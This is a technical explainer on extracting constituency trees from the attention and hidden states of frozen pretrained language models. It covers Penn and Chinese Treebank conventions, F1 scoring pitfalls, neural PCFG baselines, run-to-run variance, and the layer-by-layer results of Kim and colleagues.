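# Extracting constituency trees from pretrained language models without syntactic annotation

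## Constituents, treebanks and pretrained language models

Constituency parsing divides a sentence into nested groups of words that form a tree. Since the 1990s, most parsers have learned to do this from treebanks, which are collections of sentences with trees that human annotators have drawn or corrected. Pretrained language models such as Google's BERT and OpenAI's GPT-2 instead learn to predict words in ordinary text, without being shown any trees. Around 2020, researchers began to extract trees from these models and compare them with the annotators' trees.

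### What counts as a constituent

A span is any run of adjacent words, and a constituent is a span that behaves as one grammatical unit. To test whether a span is a constituent, linguists change the sentence that contains it, such as "they watched a film this afternoon", and ask whether the result is still good English.

One kind of change is substitution. The pronoun "it" can replace "a film" ("they watched it this afternoon"), "then" can replace "this afternoon", and "did so" can replace everything after "they". Another is movement, as in "this afternoon they watched a film" and "it was a film that they watched this afternoon". Constituents can also stand alone as answers. "A film" can answer "what did they watch?", and "this afternoon" can answer "when did they watch it?". No pronoun can replace the span "film this", and it cannot move or stand alone as an answer.

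Constituency tests do not always agree. In "They did so this afternoon", "did so" stands for "watched a film", which suggests that the phrase is a unit. But in "they watched a film this afternoon and a play this evening", "and" seems to join "a film this afternoon" to a matching unit. "Watched a film" and "a film this afternoon" overlap, but neither contains the other, so one tree cannot include both as units. Most theories of syntax reject the second. Linguists weigh the test results as evidence, and several of the extraction methods automate the tests.

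The gold tree, meaning the tree that annotators assign in a treebank, includes neither candidate. In the style of the Penn Treebank it looks like this:

```
S
├── NP   they
└── VP
    ├── watched
    ├── NP   a film
    └── NP   this afternoon
```

S marks the sentence, NP a noun phrase and VP a verb phrase. The verb phrase has three parts at the same level. Of the fifteen spans of two or more words, four are constituents in the tree: the whole sentence, "watched a film this afternoon", "a film" and "this afternoon". Most extraction methods build binary trees, in which every group splits into exactly two, and a binary tree over six words always contains five such spans. Even a perfect binary parser therefore has to add a group that the annotators left out, either "watched a film" or "a film this afternoon".

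### The two treebanks

A team at the University of Pennsylvania began the Penn Treebank in 1989. *Building a Large Annotated Corpus of English* (Marcus, Marcinkiewicz and Santorini, 1993) describes its first phase, which covered more than 4.5 million words of American English. Every word has a part-of-speech tag, and over half of theText also has syntactic brackets. The sources include newswire, scientific abstracts, IBM manuals and passages of Mark Twain. Parsing research mostly uses the newspaper portion, one million words from the 1989 *Wall Street Journal*, which Marcus, Santorini and colleagues released under licence in *Treebank-3* (1999). Bies, Mott and Warner revised these trees in *English News Text Treebank* (2015) and counted 49,191 sentences.

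An annotated tree holds more than the drawing above. In full, without the function tags described below, the example reads:

```
(S (NP (PRP they))
   (VP (VBD watched)
       (NP (DT a) (NN film))
       (NP (DT this) (NN afternoon))))
```

Each word has one of 36 part-of-speech tags, such as PRP for a personal pronoun or VBD for a past-tense verb, and 12 further tags cover punctuation and currency symbols. Each bracket has a label. Some trees also contain null elements, which are placeholders for things the writer left out but a reader understands, such as the subject of "to visit Mexico". The later *Bracketing Guidelines for Treebank II Style* (Bies, Ferguson and colleagues, 1995) include function tags, which mark grammatical roles and kinds of adverbial.

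The way the annotators worked affected the structure of the trees. A parser called Fidditch, written by Donald Hindle, produced fragments of structure, which the annotators joined together and corrected. In an early trial, they had great difficulty telling a verb's arguments (the film that one watches) from its adjuncts (the afternoon on which one watches it). Letting them ignore the distinction in unclear cases raised their output by 150 to 200 words an hour. Marcus and colleagues concluded that annotators could not make the distinction consistently when required to, so the project did not require it. This partly explains the flat verb phrase in the example, where "a film" and "this afternoon" attach at the same level. The annotators also left most of the internal structure of noun phrases unbracketed.

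The Chinese Treebank came out of the same university some years later. *Building a Large-Scale Annotated Chinese Corpus* (Xue, Chiou and Palmer) describes its first instalment, 100,000 words of Xinhua news agency text published between 1994 and 1998, and plans for another 400,000 words from more varied sources. Chinese is written without spaces between words, so the annotators had to segment the text into words before tagging and bracketing it. The guidelines by Xue, Xia and colleagues (2000) provide 23 syntactic labels, 26 function tags and 7 tags for null elements.

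The Chinese project did separate arguments from adjuncts, by where they attach in the tree. An argument sits beside the verb, while an adjunct attaches to a verb phrase that is already complete. In the English example, this rule would put "watched a film" in its own verb phrase, inside a larger one that adds "this afternoon". Two careful teams can thus give the same kind of phrase different trees, so a model's output that departs from the gold tree is not necessarily wrong. Like the English annotators, the Chinese annotators left strings of nouns flat, because working out which noun modifies which took too long and the answer was often ambiguous.

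### The parts of a transformer that matter here

These models are transformers, a neural network design from 2017. A transformer first cuts text into tokens, usually one for a common word and several, called subwords, for a rarer word. The leaves of a syntax tree are whole words, so an extraction method has to recombine the subwords of each split word. Kim, Choi and colleagues (2020), in *Are Pre-trained Language Models Aware of Phrases?*, tried several ways and got the best results from averaging the numbers the model computes for a word's subwords.

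Those numbers come from a stack of layers. At every layer each token has a hidden state, a list of 768 numbers in the smaller ("base") models of that period and 1,024 in the "large" ones. From one layer to the next, the hidden state of a token takes in information from other tokens, and attention heads control how much comes from where. For each token $i$ a head computes a query vector $q_i$, and for each token $j$ a key vector $k_j$. The weight that token $i$ gives to token $j$ is

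$$a_{ij} = \frac{\exp(q_i \cdot k_j / \sqrt{d})}{\sum_m \exp(q_i \cdot k_m / \sqrt{d})}$$

where $d$ is the length of the key vectors. The weights for one token are positive and sum to one, and together they make up its attention distribution. A base model has 12 layers with 12 heads each, so it offers 144 attention distributions for every word. A large model, with 24 layers of 16 heads, offers 384. Nothing in the design reserves any of them for syntax, and whoever wants a tree has to find out which ones are useful.

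Two kinds of training matter, and *Linguistic Structure Induction from Language Models* (Momen, 2024) gives the mathematics of both. A masked language model, such as BERT or its successor RoBERTa, learns to fill in hidden words in a sentence from the words on both sides. An autoregressive language model learns to predict each word from the words before it. GPT-2 and nearly all of the large chat models that came later are autoregressive. XLNet, which appears often in this literature, predicts words in shuffled orders and so can use context from both sides. The kind of training affects what one can extract. BERT's representation of "watched" can depend on "afternoon", but GPT-2's can depend only on "they" and "watched" itself.

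### What "without syntactic annotation" means

Researchers have used words like "unsupervised" for rather different procedures. Five are worth keeping apart.

| Approach | What researchers train | Training material | Gold trees in training? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extraction from a frozen model | Nothing; the pretrained model stays as it is | None | No |
| Adaptation on raw text | A pretrained model, or a small addition to it | Plain sentences | No |
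| Grammar learned from scratch | A model designed to build trees | Plain sentences | No |
| Probe | A small model that reads a frozen model's hidden states | Treebank | Yes |
| Supervised parser | A complete parser | Treebank | Yes |

Extraction and adaptation are naturally compared with learning a grammar from scratch, which also requires no gold trees in training. *Multilingual Chart-based Constituency Parse Extraction from Pre-trained Language Models* (Kim, Li and Lee, 2020) describes the difference in terms of probability. A learned grammar, such as a probabilistic context-free grammar (PCFG), models $p(S,T)$, the joint probability of a sentence $S$ and a tree $T$. Because the true tree is unknown during training, the model has to sum over the possible trees or approximate that sum. A language model represents only $p(S)$ and is trained without trees, so any tree has to be computed afterwards.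 The training text also differs, as grammars usually learn from the treebank's own sentences with the brackets removed, while language models learn from general collections such as Wikipedia.

Probing and extraction are easy to confuse because both use a frozen model to study syntax. But a probe is trained on gold trees, so the quality of the trees it produces may be partly due to that training. Extraction avoids this ambiguity by applying a fixed formula to the frozen model.

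In this field, "without annotation" nearly always means without annotation in training. Kim and colleagues had 144 or 384 attention heads to choose from, and they picked the layer, head and distance formula by testing combinations on a held-out set of annotated sentences. They used those trees to choose the settings, not to train the model. Momen makes the broader point that supervision comes in degrees, since some methods that use no trees still rely on part-of-speech tags.

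### From latent trees to frozen models

Attempts to learn grammar from plain text long predate neural language models, with PCFGs in the 1990s and statistical models of constituents in the early 2000s. The neural work that led to the present methods grew quickly in 2018 and 2019, with models that treat the tree as a latent variable the network must infer. Yikang Shen and colleagues built the Parsing-Reading-Predict Network, a language model that estimates a syntactic distance for every gap between neighbouring words. Splitting the sentence at the largest distance, then repeating this on each part, produces a tree. Their Ordered Neurons model followed a year later. Drozdov and colleagues instead built DIORA, which encodes all but one of a sentence's words along every possible tree at once and then tries to recover the missing word.

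A separate group of latent-tree models learned whatever trees helped with another task, such as classifying sentences. Williams and colleagues, and also Nangia and Bowman, examined such trees in 2018 and found little resemblance to those of linguists, so a network can evidently use a tree that does not reflect English grammar.

Each of these systems had a component designed to build trees. David Mareček and Rudolf Rosa did without one and computed constituency trees from the attention of an ordinary transformer trained to translate. In 2020 Kim and colleagues did much the same with the general-purpose language models BERT, GPT-2, RoBERTa and XLNet, in two sizes each. They had noticed that in a grid of attention weights, neighbouring words with similar rows tend to form blocks, which often match phrases. In one sentence, for example, "the price of plastics" and "took off in 1987" formed blocks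 in the seventh layer of XLNet. Their method requires no training and uses the difference between two neighbouring words' attention distributions as the syntactic distance between them. Wu and colleagues published another extraction method the same year.

Those models date from 2018 and 2019 and are very small by 2026 standards. Most of what researchers know about extracting trees from frozen models still comes from them, so these findings are best read as describing that generation of models.

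### Why extract trees at all

One practical motive for extracting trees is that treebanks are expensive to build, and most languages have none of any size. At Penn, annotators with three or four months' experience corrected a parser's output at about 750 to well over 1,000 words an hour. Xue and colleagues found that annotating 6,731 words of Chinese from scratch took 28 hours, or roughly 240 words an hour. Starting from an automatic parser's draft cut the time by 42 percent with almost no change in accuracy, but they had trained that parser on 80,000 words of finished trees. A language without a treebank has no such parser. Trees extracted from a pretrained language model might serve as the draft instead, if they were accurate enough. The Chinese parser got about three in four brackets right, and a worse draft would leave annotators with more to correct.

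Grammars learned from scratch have the same appeal, but Kim and colleagues note in their multilingual paper that the success of these grammars in English has been hard to repeat in other languages, and that each language usually needs its own grammar. A single multilingual language model already covers about a hundred languages.

The other motive is scientific. If a fixed, simple calculation on a frozen model yields trees close to the gold ones, the model must already contain information about phrases, and must have learned it from predicting words. That would bear on how much grammar a learner can pick up from text alone. Researchers still disagree about how close the trees need to be. In a review of the field in early 2024, Momen judged that the published scores were often too weak to show that language models follow linguists' theories.

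The two motives can conflict. Someone who wants a parser should welcome anything that improves it, including a built-in preference for the tree shapes common in English. The same preference is a problem for someone who wants to know what the model has learned, because it raises the score without providing evidence about the model.

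## Scoring a tree against the Penn and Chinese Treebanks

A parser's treebank score depends on the trees it produces, but also on which sentences researchers use, what they delete from them and how they average the results. In *An Empirical Comparison of Unsupervised Constituency Parsing Methods*, Li, Cao and colleagues (2020) found that changing the metric could shift the score of the same trees by more than 20 points, and that several papers had compared scores computed in different ways. Since 2019 most researchers have followed one procedure, with small variations that still affect the scores.

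### Preparing the sentences and the gold trees

The *Wall Street Journal* part of the Penn Treebank comes in 25 numbered sections. Parsing researchers train on sections 2 to 21, choose settings on section 22 and report results on section 23, which has 2,416 sentences. The split matters even for a parser that never trains on trees, since anyone who wants to compare several settings should do so on section 22. For Chinese, Kim, Dyer and Rush (2019), in *Compound Probabilistic Context-Free Grammars for Grammar Induction*, took version 5.1 of the Chinese Treebank and the split that Chen and Manning had used in 2014. Many later papers copied their preparation of the data and their scoring script. (Yoon Kim, the first author, had no part in the study of frozen models by Taeuk Kim and colleagues.)

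The next steps simplify the gold trees. They remove labels and function tags because the comparison concerns only which words belong together, and null elements because the text a parser reads does not contain them. They also remove punctuation, because the Penn guidelines specify where a comma or full stop belongs in the tree, and a parser that has never seen an annotated tree cannot know these conventions. *Improved Latent Tree Induction with Distant Supervision via Span Constraints* (2021) argues that it matters little whether such a parser follows them, provided it treats punctuation consistently, so leaving punctuation out gives a more reliable evaluation.

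Some brackets contain only one other bracket. In "they hope to visit Mexico", the annotators put a clause bracket around an invisible subject and the verb phrase "to visit Mexico". Once the invisible subject is removed, the clause and the verb phrase cover the same three words. Researchers collapse such a stack, called a unary chain, so that the span counts once.

Finally, the scoring script ignores trivial spans, which are single words and the whole sentence. Every possible tree contains them, so counting them would inflate the score. *Unsupervised Parsing via Constituency Tests* (Cao, Kitaev and Klein, 2020) and *Co-training an Unsupervised Constituency Parser with Weak Supervision* (2021) both describe these same steps.

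### Precision, recall and F1 on one sentence

Two sets of spans remain for each sentence, the parser's and the annotators'. Precision $P$ is the share of the parser's spans that also occur in the gold tree. Recall $R$ is the share of the gold spans that the parser found. F1 is their harmonic mean, and if the parser proposes $p$ spans, the gold tree has $g$ and $m$ of them match, it comes to

$$F_1 = \frac{2PR}{P+R} = \frac{2m}{p+g}$$

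Suppose that a parser produces this binary tree for the earlier example:

```
(they ((watched (a film)) (this afternoon)))
```

The parser's tree has four spans besides the whole sentence: "watched a film this afternoon", "watched a film", "a film" and "this afternoon". The gold tree has the same spans except "watched a film", which the annotators did not bracket. Precision is therefore 3/4, recall is 1, and F1 is 6/7, or 0.857.

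The right-branching tree splits off the first word at every step:

```
(they (watched (a (film (this afternoon)))))
```

The right-branching tree has four spans, all running to the end of the sentence. Two of them, "watched a film this afternoon" and "this afternoon", are in the gold tree, while "a film this afternoon" and "film this afternoon" are not. Precision is 2/4, recall is 2/3, and F1 is 4/7, or 0.571. A rule that uses no information about English therefore scores above 0.5 on an ordinary sentence. The left-branching tree, whose spans all begin with "they", scores zero.

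The first parser made no mistake that the gold tree could reveal, and it still lost 14 points. Since a binary tree over $n$ words always has $n-2$ non-trivial spans, the most it can score on a sentence is

$$F_1^{\max} = \frac{2g}{(n-2)+g}$$

To find the ceiling for a whole test set, researchers split the flat phrases of the gold trees into binary branches and score the result against the original trees. Kim, Dyer and Rush put the ceiling at 84.3 for Penn and 81.1 for Chinese, on the 0-to-100 scale that papers use. *Learning Syntax from Naturally-Occurring Bracketings* (2021) gives the same Penn figure and the same reason for it. By the formula, a ceiling of 84.3 means that annotators bracketed roughly three of every four spans that a binary tree must contain, as in the example, while the Chinese ceiling implies closer to two in three.

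Scoring the parser against binarized gold trees instead would raise the maximum score to 100, but it requires a rule for splitting flat phrases. If the rule groups the last two parts of the verb phrase, the gold tree gains the span "a film this afternoon". The first parser's tree and the right-branching tree then both score 0.75. The comparison no longer distinguishes a sensible analysis from a mechanical one, because the splitting rule has the same rightward bias as the baseline.

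### How other scoring rules change the result

The same two trees show the effect of each choice in the procedure. The punctuation row is for the sentence with a full stop added, assuming that the first parser attaches the full stop at the top of the tree.

| Scoring rule | Tree with "watched a film" | Right-branching tree |
|---|---|---|
| Standard procedure | 0.857 | 0.571 |
| Whole-sentence span counted | 0.889 | 0.667 |
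| Full stop kept | 0.750 | 0 |
| Flat gold phrases split to the right | 0.750 | 0.750 |

Punctuation has the largest effect on the score. Every span of a right-branching tree ends at the last token. If that token is a full stop, which the annotators attach to the sentence as a whole, almost none of the spans can match those in the annotated tree. When Li and colleagues kept punctuation, the right-branching baseline on the Penn test set fell from 39.6 to 0.5. It rose back to 39.0 after they moved the final full stop to the top of each tree and reattached the other marks by a simple rule.

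Drozdov and colleagues scored DIORA on the full test set, keeping punctuation, making the gold trees binary and counting trivial spans, according to the appendix of *Unsupervised Latent Tree Induction with Deep Inside-Outside Recursive Autoencoders* (2019). *Hierarchical Token Merging with Recursive Autoencoders for Unsupervised Grammar Induction* (Kemal and Lieck, 2026) cites DIORA's score from that work as 55.7, against 16.5 for a right-branching baseline. With no punctuation and the original flat trees, Li and colleagues measured 47.8 for DIORA and 39.6 for right-branching. DIORA's lead fell from 39 points to 8, but not all of the change comes from the scoring, because Li and colleagues also trained DIORA on different text.

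Older papers often report results on WSJ-10, the 7,422 sentences of the corpus that have at most ten words after punctuation is removed. Scores on these sentences are much higher. *Ordered Neurons* (2018), by Shen and colleagues, reports 56.6 for right-branching trees on WSJ-10 and 39.8 on the full test set. WSJ-10 also draws on every section of the treebank, and some systems learned from the same sentences they were tested on. Klein and Manning's constituent-context model (2002) originally scored 71.9 in this way. Li and colleagues measured 63.0 for it on short sentences after separating training from test data.

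### Averaging over sentences or over spans

Sentence F1 is the average of the F1 scores of individual sentences. Corpus F1 is a single score calculated from the total numbers of matching, predicted and gold spans in the test set. Suppose the test set held only the example and one sentence of 26 words, in which the right-branching tree finds 4 of 16 gold spans. The short sentence scores 0.571 and the long one 0.200, so sentence F1 is 0.386. Corpus F1 is $2 \times 6 / (28 + 19)$, or 0.255. It is lower because, unlike sentence F1, it gives more weight to long sentences, which have more spans and are harder to parse.

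On the Penn test set, Kim, Dyer and Rush report 39.5 for right-branching trees by sentence F1 and 36.1 by corpus F1. The standard scoring program for supervised parsers, evalb, pools spans over the corpus as corpus F1 does, but it also counts the whole-sentence span and counts duplicated spans separately. It gives right-branching trees 39.6, which is close to their sentence F1 only by coincidence. For other parsers, sentence F1 and evalb scores can differ by several points, and the ranking can change. In tests by Li and colleagues, Seginer's 2007 incremental parser scored two points above the right-branching baseline by sentence F1 but about a point and a half below it by evalb.

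Li and colleagues recommended evalb because everyone can run the same program. Most researchers kept using sentence F1, and all scores below are sentence F1 unless otherwise noted.

Even when the metric is the same, right-branching trees score 39.8 in *Ordered Neurons*, 39.5 in the paper by Kim, Dyer and Rush, and 39.4 in the study by Taeuk Kim and colleagues. Each sentence has only one right-branching tree, so the difference must come from the data preparation or the script. None of these papers explains it, but the other baselines offer a clue. *Ordered Neurons* reports scores about 0.3 higher than Taeuk Kim and colleagues do for trees of quite different shapes, with 9.0 against 8.7 for left-branching trees and 18.4 against 18.1 for random trees.

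That pattern would arise if one test set included a few one-word sentences, which have no non-trivial spans and receive a perfect score from a widely copied script. About ten such sentences would move the averages by this much, and papers differ in whether they include them. *Unsupervised Parsing by Searching for Frequent Word Sequences among Sentences* (2024), for example, scores only sentences of two words or more. This explanation is likely but unconfirmed. It cannot account for the scores of balanced trees, which are 24.5 in one paper and 18.5 in the other, presumably because the two teams built the trees differently. In any case, a difference of less than half a point between two papers is not evidence that one parser is better.

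### Baselines, ceilings and supervised parsers

Kim, Dyer and Rush supply a set of reference points for both treebanks.

| Trees | Penn | Chinese |
|---|---|---|
| Left-branching | 8.7 | 9.7 |
| Random | 19.2 | 15.7 |
| Right-branching | 39.5 | 20.0 |
| Best possible binary trees | 84.3 | 81.1 |

Right-branching does well in English because English tends to put the word that governs a phrase before its complement, as in "eat food" or "to Canada", so each verb phrase contains the next phrase at its right edge. In Chinese, where relative clauses and most other modifiers come before the noun, right-branching scores only about four points higher than random trees. A score of 35 would be a considerable success in Chinese but would not beat the simplest baseline, right-branching, in English.

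The English baseline is also very uneven. Label recall is the share of gold constituents of one type, such as verb phrases, whose spans a parser finds. Taeuk Kim and colleagues report it for the baselines:

| Trees | Noun phrases | Verb phrases | Prepositional phrases | Subordinate clauses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Left-branching | 11% | 0% | 5% | 5% |
| Random | 23% | 12% | 18% | 8% |
| Right-branching | 24% | 71% | 42% | 68% |

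Right-branching trees find most verb phrases and subordinate clauses, which usually run to the end of the sentence, but they find noun phrases no more often than random trees do. Two parsers with an F1 of 40 can therefore find very different constituents, and one that identifies short noun phrases but misses long clauses may capture more about English than its F1 suggests. For this reason, recall for each label is worth checking whenever a paper reports it.

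Supervised parsers score much higher. By 2019, one that used BERT and was trained on treebanks had reached 95.8 on Penn and 91.8 on Chinese. Later gains in English have been small because there is so little room left for improvement. These scores are not quite comparable with the others because they come from evalb, which credits a span only if its label is also correct. The ceiling of 84.3 doesn't apply either, because supervised parsers learn to produce flat phrases from their training data. Part of the gap between an unsupervised parser at 60 and a supervised one at 96 comes from annotation conventions that nobody could infer from plain text, such as Penn's flat verb phrases.

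### Grammars learned from raw text

The natural competitor for a tree extracted from a language model is a PCFG, a set of rewrite rules with probabilities, learned from plain sentences. In the form these papers use, there are three kinds of rule:

$$S \to A \qquad A \to B\;C \qquad T \to w$$

The start symbol $S$ becomes a phrase symbol $A$. A phrase symbol splits into two symbols, and a word-class symbol $T$ becomes a word $w$. The symbols start with no meaning. One may come to behave like a noun phrase, but only if that helps explain the training text.

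The probability of a tree is the product of the probabilities of its rules. The probability of a sentence is the sum over every tree that could produce it, and training adjusts the rules to make the training sentences as probable as possible. Adding up the trees one by one is impractical because a six-word sentence has 42 possible binary trees and a twenty-word sentence has about 1.8 billion, without counting the choice of symbols for the nodes.

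The inside algorithm obtains the sum without listing the trees. It works through the spans from short to long, and for each span and symbol it stores the total probability $\beta$ that the symbol produces exactly those words. For a single word, this is the probability of the rule $T \to w$. For a span from word $i$ to word $j$, the algorithm considers each place $k$ where the span could divide:

$$\beta_{i,j}(A) = \sum_{k=i}^{j-1} \sum_{B,C} \pi(A \to B\,C)\; \beta_{i,k}(B)\; \beta_{k+1,j}(C)$$

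Here $\pi$ is the probability of a rule. For "watched a film", the algorithm adds the probability of combining "watched" with "a film" to that of combining "watched a" with "film", using the totals already computed for those smaller pieces. A twenty-word sentence has only 210 spans, and the work grows with the cube of the sentence's length. Because the calculation uses only sums and products, gradient descent can train the rule probabilities. Replacing the sum at each step with its largest term gives the CKY algorithm, which returns the most probable tree.

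Researchers had known this algorithm since the 1970s, but it produced poor grammars. When Kim, Dyer and Rush treated each rule probability as a separate number to learn, the score on Penn stayed below 35, worse than right-branching. They then had a neural network compute the probabilities from a vector for each symbol, so that what it learned about one rule could carry over to similar ones. This neural PCFG averaged 50.8. An ordinary PCFG applies the same probabilities to every sentence, whatever its topic or style. Their compound PCFG gives each sentence its own vector, which shifts all the rule probabilities, and it averaged 55.2. They used gold validation trees to choose the grammar's size, so these results were not entirely free of annotation.

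Taeuk Kim and colleagues report that the neural PCFG recalls 71 percent of noun phrases and the compound PCFG 74 percent, about three times the recall of right-branching trees. For verb phrases, the two grammars' recall is 33 and 41 percent, far below that of right-branching trees.

The early neural grammars had only about 30 phrase symbols and 60 word-class symbols, because the number of possible rules rises steeply with each added symbol. Later work found ways to use more. The Simple Neural PCFG of 2023, for example, assumes that the left and right children are chosen independently once the parent symbol is known. It can then store two short lists for each parent instead of a table of every pair, which allows for thousands of symbols.

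Yamaki, Mochihashi and colleagues (2026), in *Holographic Neural PCFG for Unsupervised Parsing*, keep that assumption and change how the model scores a rule. Earlier versions passed the symbols' vectors through a general-purpose neural network. The holographic version combines the parent's vector $a$ and the child's vector $b$ by a fixed operation called circular correlation, in which $d$ is the length of the vectors:

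$$[a \star b]_k = \sum_{i=0}^{d-1} a_i\, b_{(k+i) \bmod d}$$

The score is the inner product of the result and a learned vector, with separate vectors for left children, right children and words. Swapping $a$ and $b$ changes the result, so "a verb phrase contains a noun phrase" can receive a different score from the reverse. When Yamaki and colleagues substituted two operations without this property, parsing scores fell by 12 to 14 points. The scoring component needs 99.94 percent fewer parameters than the Simple Neural PCFG's.

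The Holographic Neural PCFG averages 64.6 on Penn, a little over three-quarters of the highest score a binary parser could achieve, and 51.8 on Chinese. It reaches 68.1 on Penn with a different training objective, but that objective uses paraphrases written by a large language model, so the grammar no longer learns from the treebank's raw text alone. The plain version is therefore a fairer comparison for methods that extract trees from language models trained on billions of words. It learned from about 40,000 newspaper sentences and scored higher than every method based on a pretrained model in the comparison that Yamaki and colleagues published. The best of those methods reached 62.8.

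As the grammars are trained, however, making the sentences more probable no longer reliably makes the trees better. The holographic and simple grammars predict the test sentences about equally well, but Yamaki and colleagues suggest that training led the two models to different grammars. Several different grammars can evidently fit the same text, and the training objective does not favour the one that linguists would choose. Any model that learns from words alone could have the same problem.

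### Average runs and best runs

The random seed used to initialize a neural grammar can determine which grammar the model learns. The compound PCFG averaged 55.2 over four runs, with a best of 60.1. The constituency-test parser of Cao, Kitaev and Klein, which uses the pretrained model RoBERTa, averaged 62.8 over four runs, with a best of 65.9. They compared the averages and reported an improvement of 7.6 points. The improvement would have been 2.7 points if they had compared their average with the compound PCFG's best run.

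Papers do not always make clear whether a score is an average over several runs or the best run, and the difference can decide whether a parser beats the baseline. *Ordered Neurons* lists a version of the Parsing-Reading-Predict Network that averaged 35.0 on the Penn test set, below the right-branching baseline, and reached 42.8 in its best run, above it. The best run is also hard to identify in practice, because a user who trains five grammars and has no gold trees to score them against cannot tell which one is good.

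Scores for the same model sometimes differ between training runs by as much as the field has gained in several years. The Simple Neural PCFG originally scored 65.1 on Penn. When Yamaki and colleagues retrained it with the published code and settings, five runs averaged 59.7 with a standard deviation of 4.3. With that much variation, the best of five runs would typically score about five points above the average. Their own model varied by only 0.4, and that consistency may matter more in practice than its higher score. The variation was extreme in Japanese, where their five runs of the original neural PCFG averaged 29.2 with a standard deviation of 21.9, so some runs produced a reasonable grammar and others produced practically none.

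Kemal and Lieck call this a seed lottery. Their model compresses a sentence into a single vector by merging neighbouring words, and they trained it on a small artificial grammar instead of a treebank. With identical data and settings, the share of its trees that the grammar permitted ranged from 1 to 100 percent across seeds. They attribute this variation to the objective, which sums over so many trees that it has many local optima, and training can settle in a bad one.

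Kemal and Lieck's remedy relies on the tendency of good runs to resemble one another while bad runs fail in different ways. They trained many models, kept the third of them that agreed most with the rest, had these vote on individual constituents, and trained a new model on the resulting trees. The new models averaged 93 percent. They selected the models without using gold trees, although they already knew some gold-based scores when they decided how many to keep. The experiment used an artificial grammar with sentences of at most eight words, which is far simpler than the *Wall Street Journal*, so it gives stronger evidence that the problem exists than that the remedy works.

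Li and colleagues asked researchers to report means and standard deviations over several runs, and most papers on grammars now do. Trees computed by a fixed formula from a frozen model don't vary between runs because the same model and sentence always give the same tree. But picking the best of 144 attention heads by their F1 on annotated sentences is similar to picking the best of 144 runs.

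## Reading trees off the attention of a frozen model

Kim and colleagues have the simplest method for getting a tree out of a frozen model. They assume that two words belong to the same phrase if their attention distributions are similar, meaning that both words attend to the rest of the sentence in much the same way. In "they watched a film this afternoon", "this" and "afternoon" should therefore have more similar distributions than "film" and "this".

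Two words can have similar attention distributions without attending to each other. For example, "a" and "film" would count as close if both gave most of their weight to "watched". Kim and colleagues assume that a word attends mostly to words in its own phrase, which would explain why words in the same phrase have similar distributions, but they test only whether the resulting trees match the gold trees.

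### Measuring the difference between neighbours

The syntactic distance between word $w_i$ and the next word is

$$d_i = f\big(g(w_i),\, g(w_{i+1})\big)$$

The function $g$ turns a word into a list of numbers taken from the model, and $f$ measures the distance between two such lists. A sentence of $n$ words has $n-1$ distances, one for each pair of adjacent words.

For $g$, Kim and colleagues used either the word's hidden state at one layer or its attention distribution in one head. They also tried averaging a layer's attention distributions, in case the heads complement one another. This gives 12 hidden states and 156 attention distributions per word in a base model. When the model splits a word into subwords, $g$ averages over them.

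The choice of $f$ depends on $g$. For hidden states there are three options: cosine distance, which compares the directions of two vectors, L1 distance, which adds up the absolute differences, and L2 distance, which is the ordinary straight-line distance. For attention distributions $P$ and $Q$ there are two, the Jensen-Shannon and Hellinger distances:

$$\text{JSD}(P,Q) = \sqrt{\tfrac{1}{2}\sum_k p_k \log\frac{p_k}{m_k} + \tfrac{1}{2}\sum_k q_k \log\frac{q_k}{m_k}}, \qquad m_k = \frac{p_k+q_k}{2}$$

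$$\text{HEL}(P,Q) = \frac{1}{\sqrt{2}}\sqrt{\sum_k \big(\sqrt{p_k}-\sqrt{q_k}\big)^2}$$

Both are zero when the distributions are identical and grow as the weights fall on different words. Suppose that the words of a three-word sentence have the distributions (0.5, 0.3, 0.2), (0.4, 0.4, 0.2) and (0.1, 0.2, 0.7). The Hellinger distance is 0.08 between the first two words and 0.38 between the last two, so the third word splits off. (These are the standard definitions. The appendix to the paper misprints an exponent in the Hellinger formula and gives cosine as a similarity, which would reverse its meaning.)

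Pairing $f$ with $g$ gives 348 possible settings for a base model and 888 for a large one. For each model, Kim and colleagues used the setting that did best on the development set, section 22.

### Splitting at the largest distance

The distances become a tree by the procedure of Shen and colleagues, which splits the sentence at the largest distance and then does the same within each part. Suppose that the example has these distances, which are invented for illustration:

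```
they  0.50  watched  0.30  a  0.10  film  0.40  this  0.15  afternoon
```

The largest distance is 0.50, so "they" separates from the rest. In "watched a film this afternoon" the largest is 0.40, which gives "watched a film" and "this afternoon". The first of these then splits at 0.30, into "watched" and "a film". The last two pairs can split in only one way, and the result is

```
(they ((watched (a film)) (this afternoon)))
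```

This is the binary tree that scored 0.857 against the flat Penn annotation.

Only the order of the distances affects the tree. If the distance after "film" were 0.25 instead of 0.40, "watched" would split off before "this afternoon" did, and the tree would contain "a film this afternoon" in place of "watched a film". The F1 would stay at 0.857, because the annotators bracketed neither span. Distances that fall steadily from left to right always produce the right-branching tree.

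Kim and colleagues use a splitting rule that does not itself favour right-branching trees, unlike the rules in some earlier parsers. They also published higher scores for a version with a deliberate right-branching bias, but the scores below are for the version without it.

### What eight models yielded

The table gives the Penn results for all eight models, with the share of gold phrases of each type that the trees contain.

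| Model | Best setting | F1 | Noun phrases | Verb phrases | Prepositional phrases | Adverb phrases |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT-base | layer 9, average of heads | 32.4 | 42% | 28% | 31% | 63% |
| BERT-large | layer 17, average of heads | 34.2 | 43% | 27% | 39% | 57% |
| RoBERTa-base | layer 9, one head | 33.8 | 38% | 33% | 43% | 57% |
| RoBERTa-large | layer 14, one head | 34.1 | 46% | 30% | 37% | 40% |
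| GPT-2 | layer 9, one head | 37.1 | 47% | 27% | 55% | 36% |
| GPT-2 medium | layer 10, one head | 39.4 | 51% | 21% | 67% | 44% |
| XLNet-base | layer 9, average of heads | 40.1 | 56% | 26% | 38% | 68% |
| XLNet-large | layer 11, hidden state | 38.1 | 51% | 26% | 41% | 69% |
| Right-branching trees | | 39.4 | 24% | 71% | 42% | 38% |

Every model scores far above random trees, which score 18.1, but only XLNet-base beats the right-branching baseline, and by less than a point. The models are poor parsers, but they are more interesting as evidence because their trees are quite unlike right-branching ones, with about twice as many of the noun phrases and less than half of the verb phrases. Information about short phrases seems easy to read from attention in this way, but the method misses most long phrases.

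Five of the eight models find between 57 and 69 percent of adverb phrases, such as "two years ago". The compound PCFG finds 52 percent, although its overall F1 is 15 points higher than that of the best of the eight. Kim and colleagues found that the attention patterns of words such as "two", "ago", "too" and "far" differed from those of neighbouring words. The high recall may therefore depend partly on a few distinctive words and less on a general representation of adverb phrases.

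The best settings come from layers between about two-fifths and three-quarters of the way up the model. Scores tend to be lower near the bottom and at the very top, except in GPT-2, where they fall from the lower layers to the higher ones.

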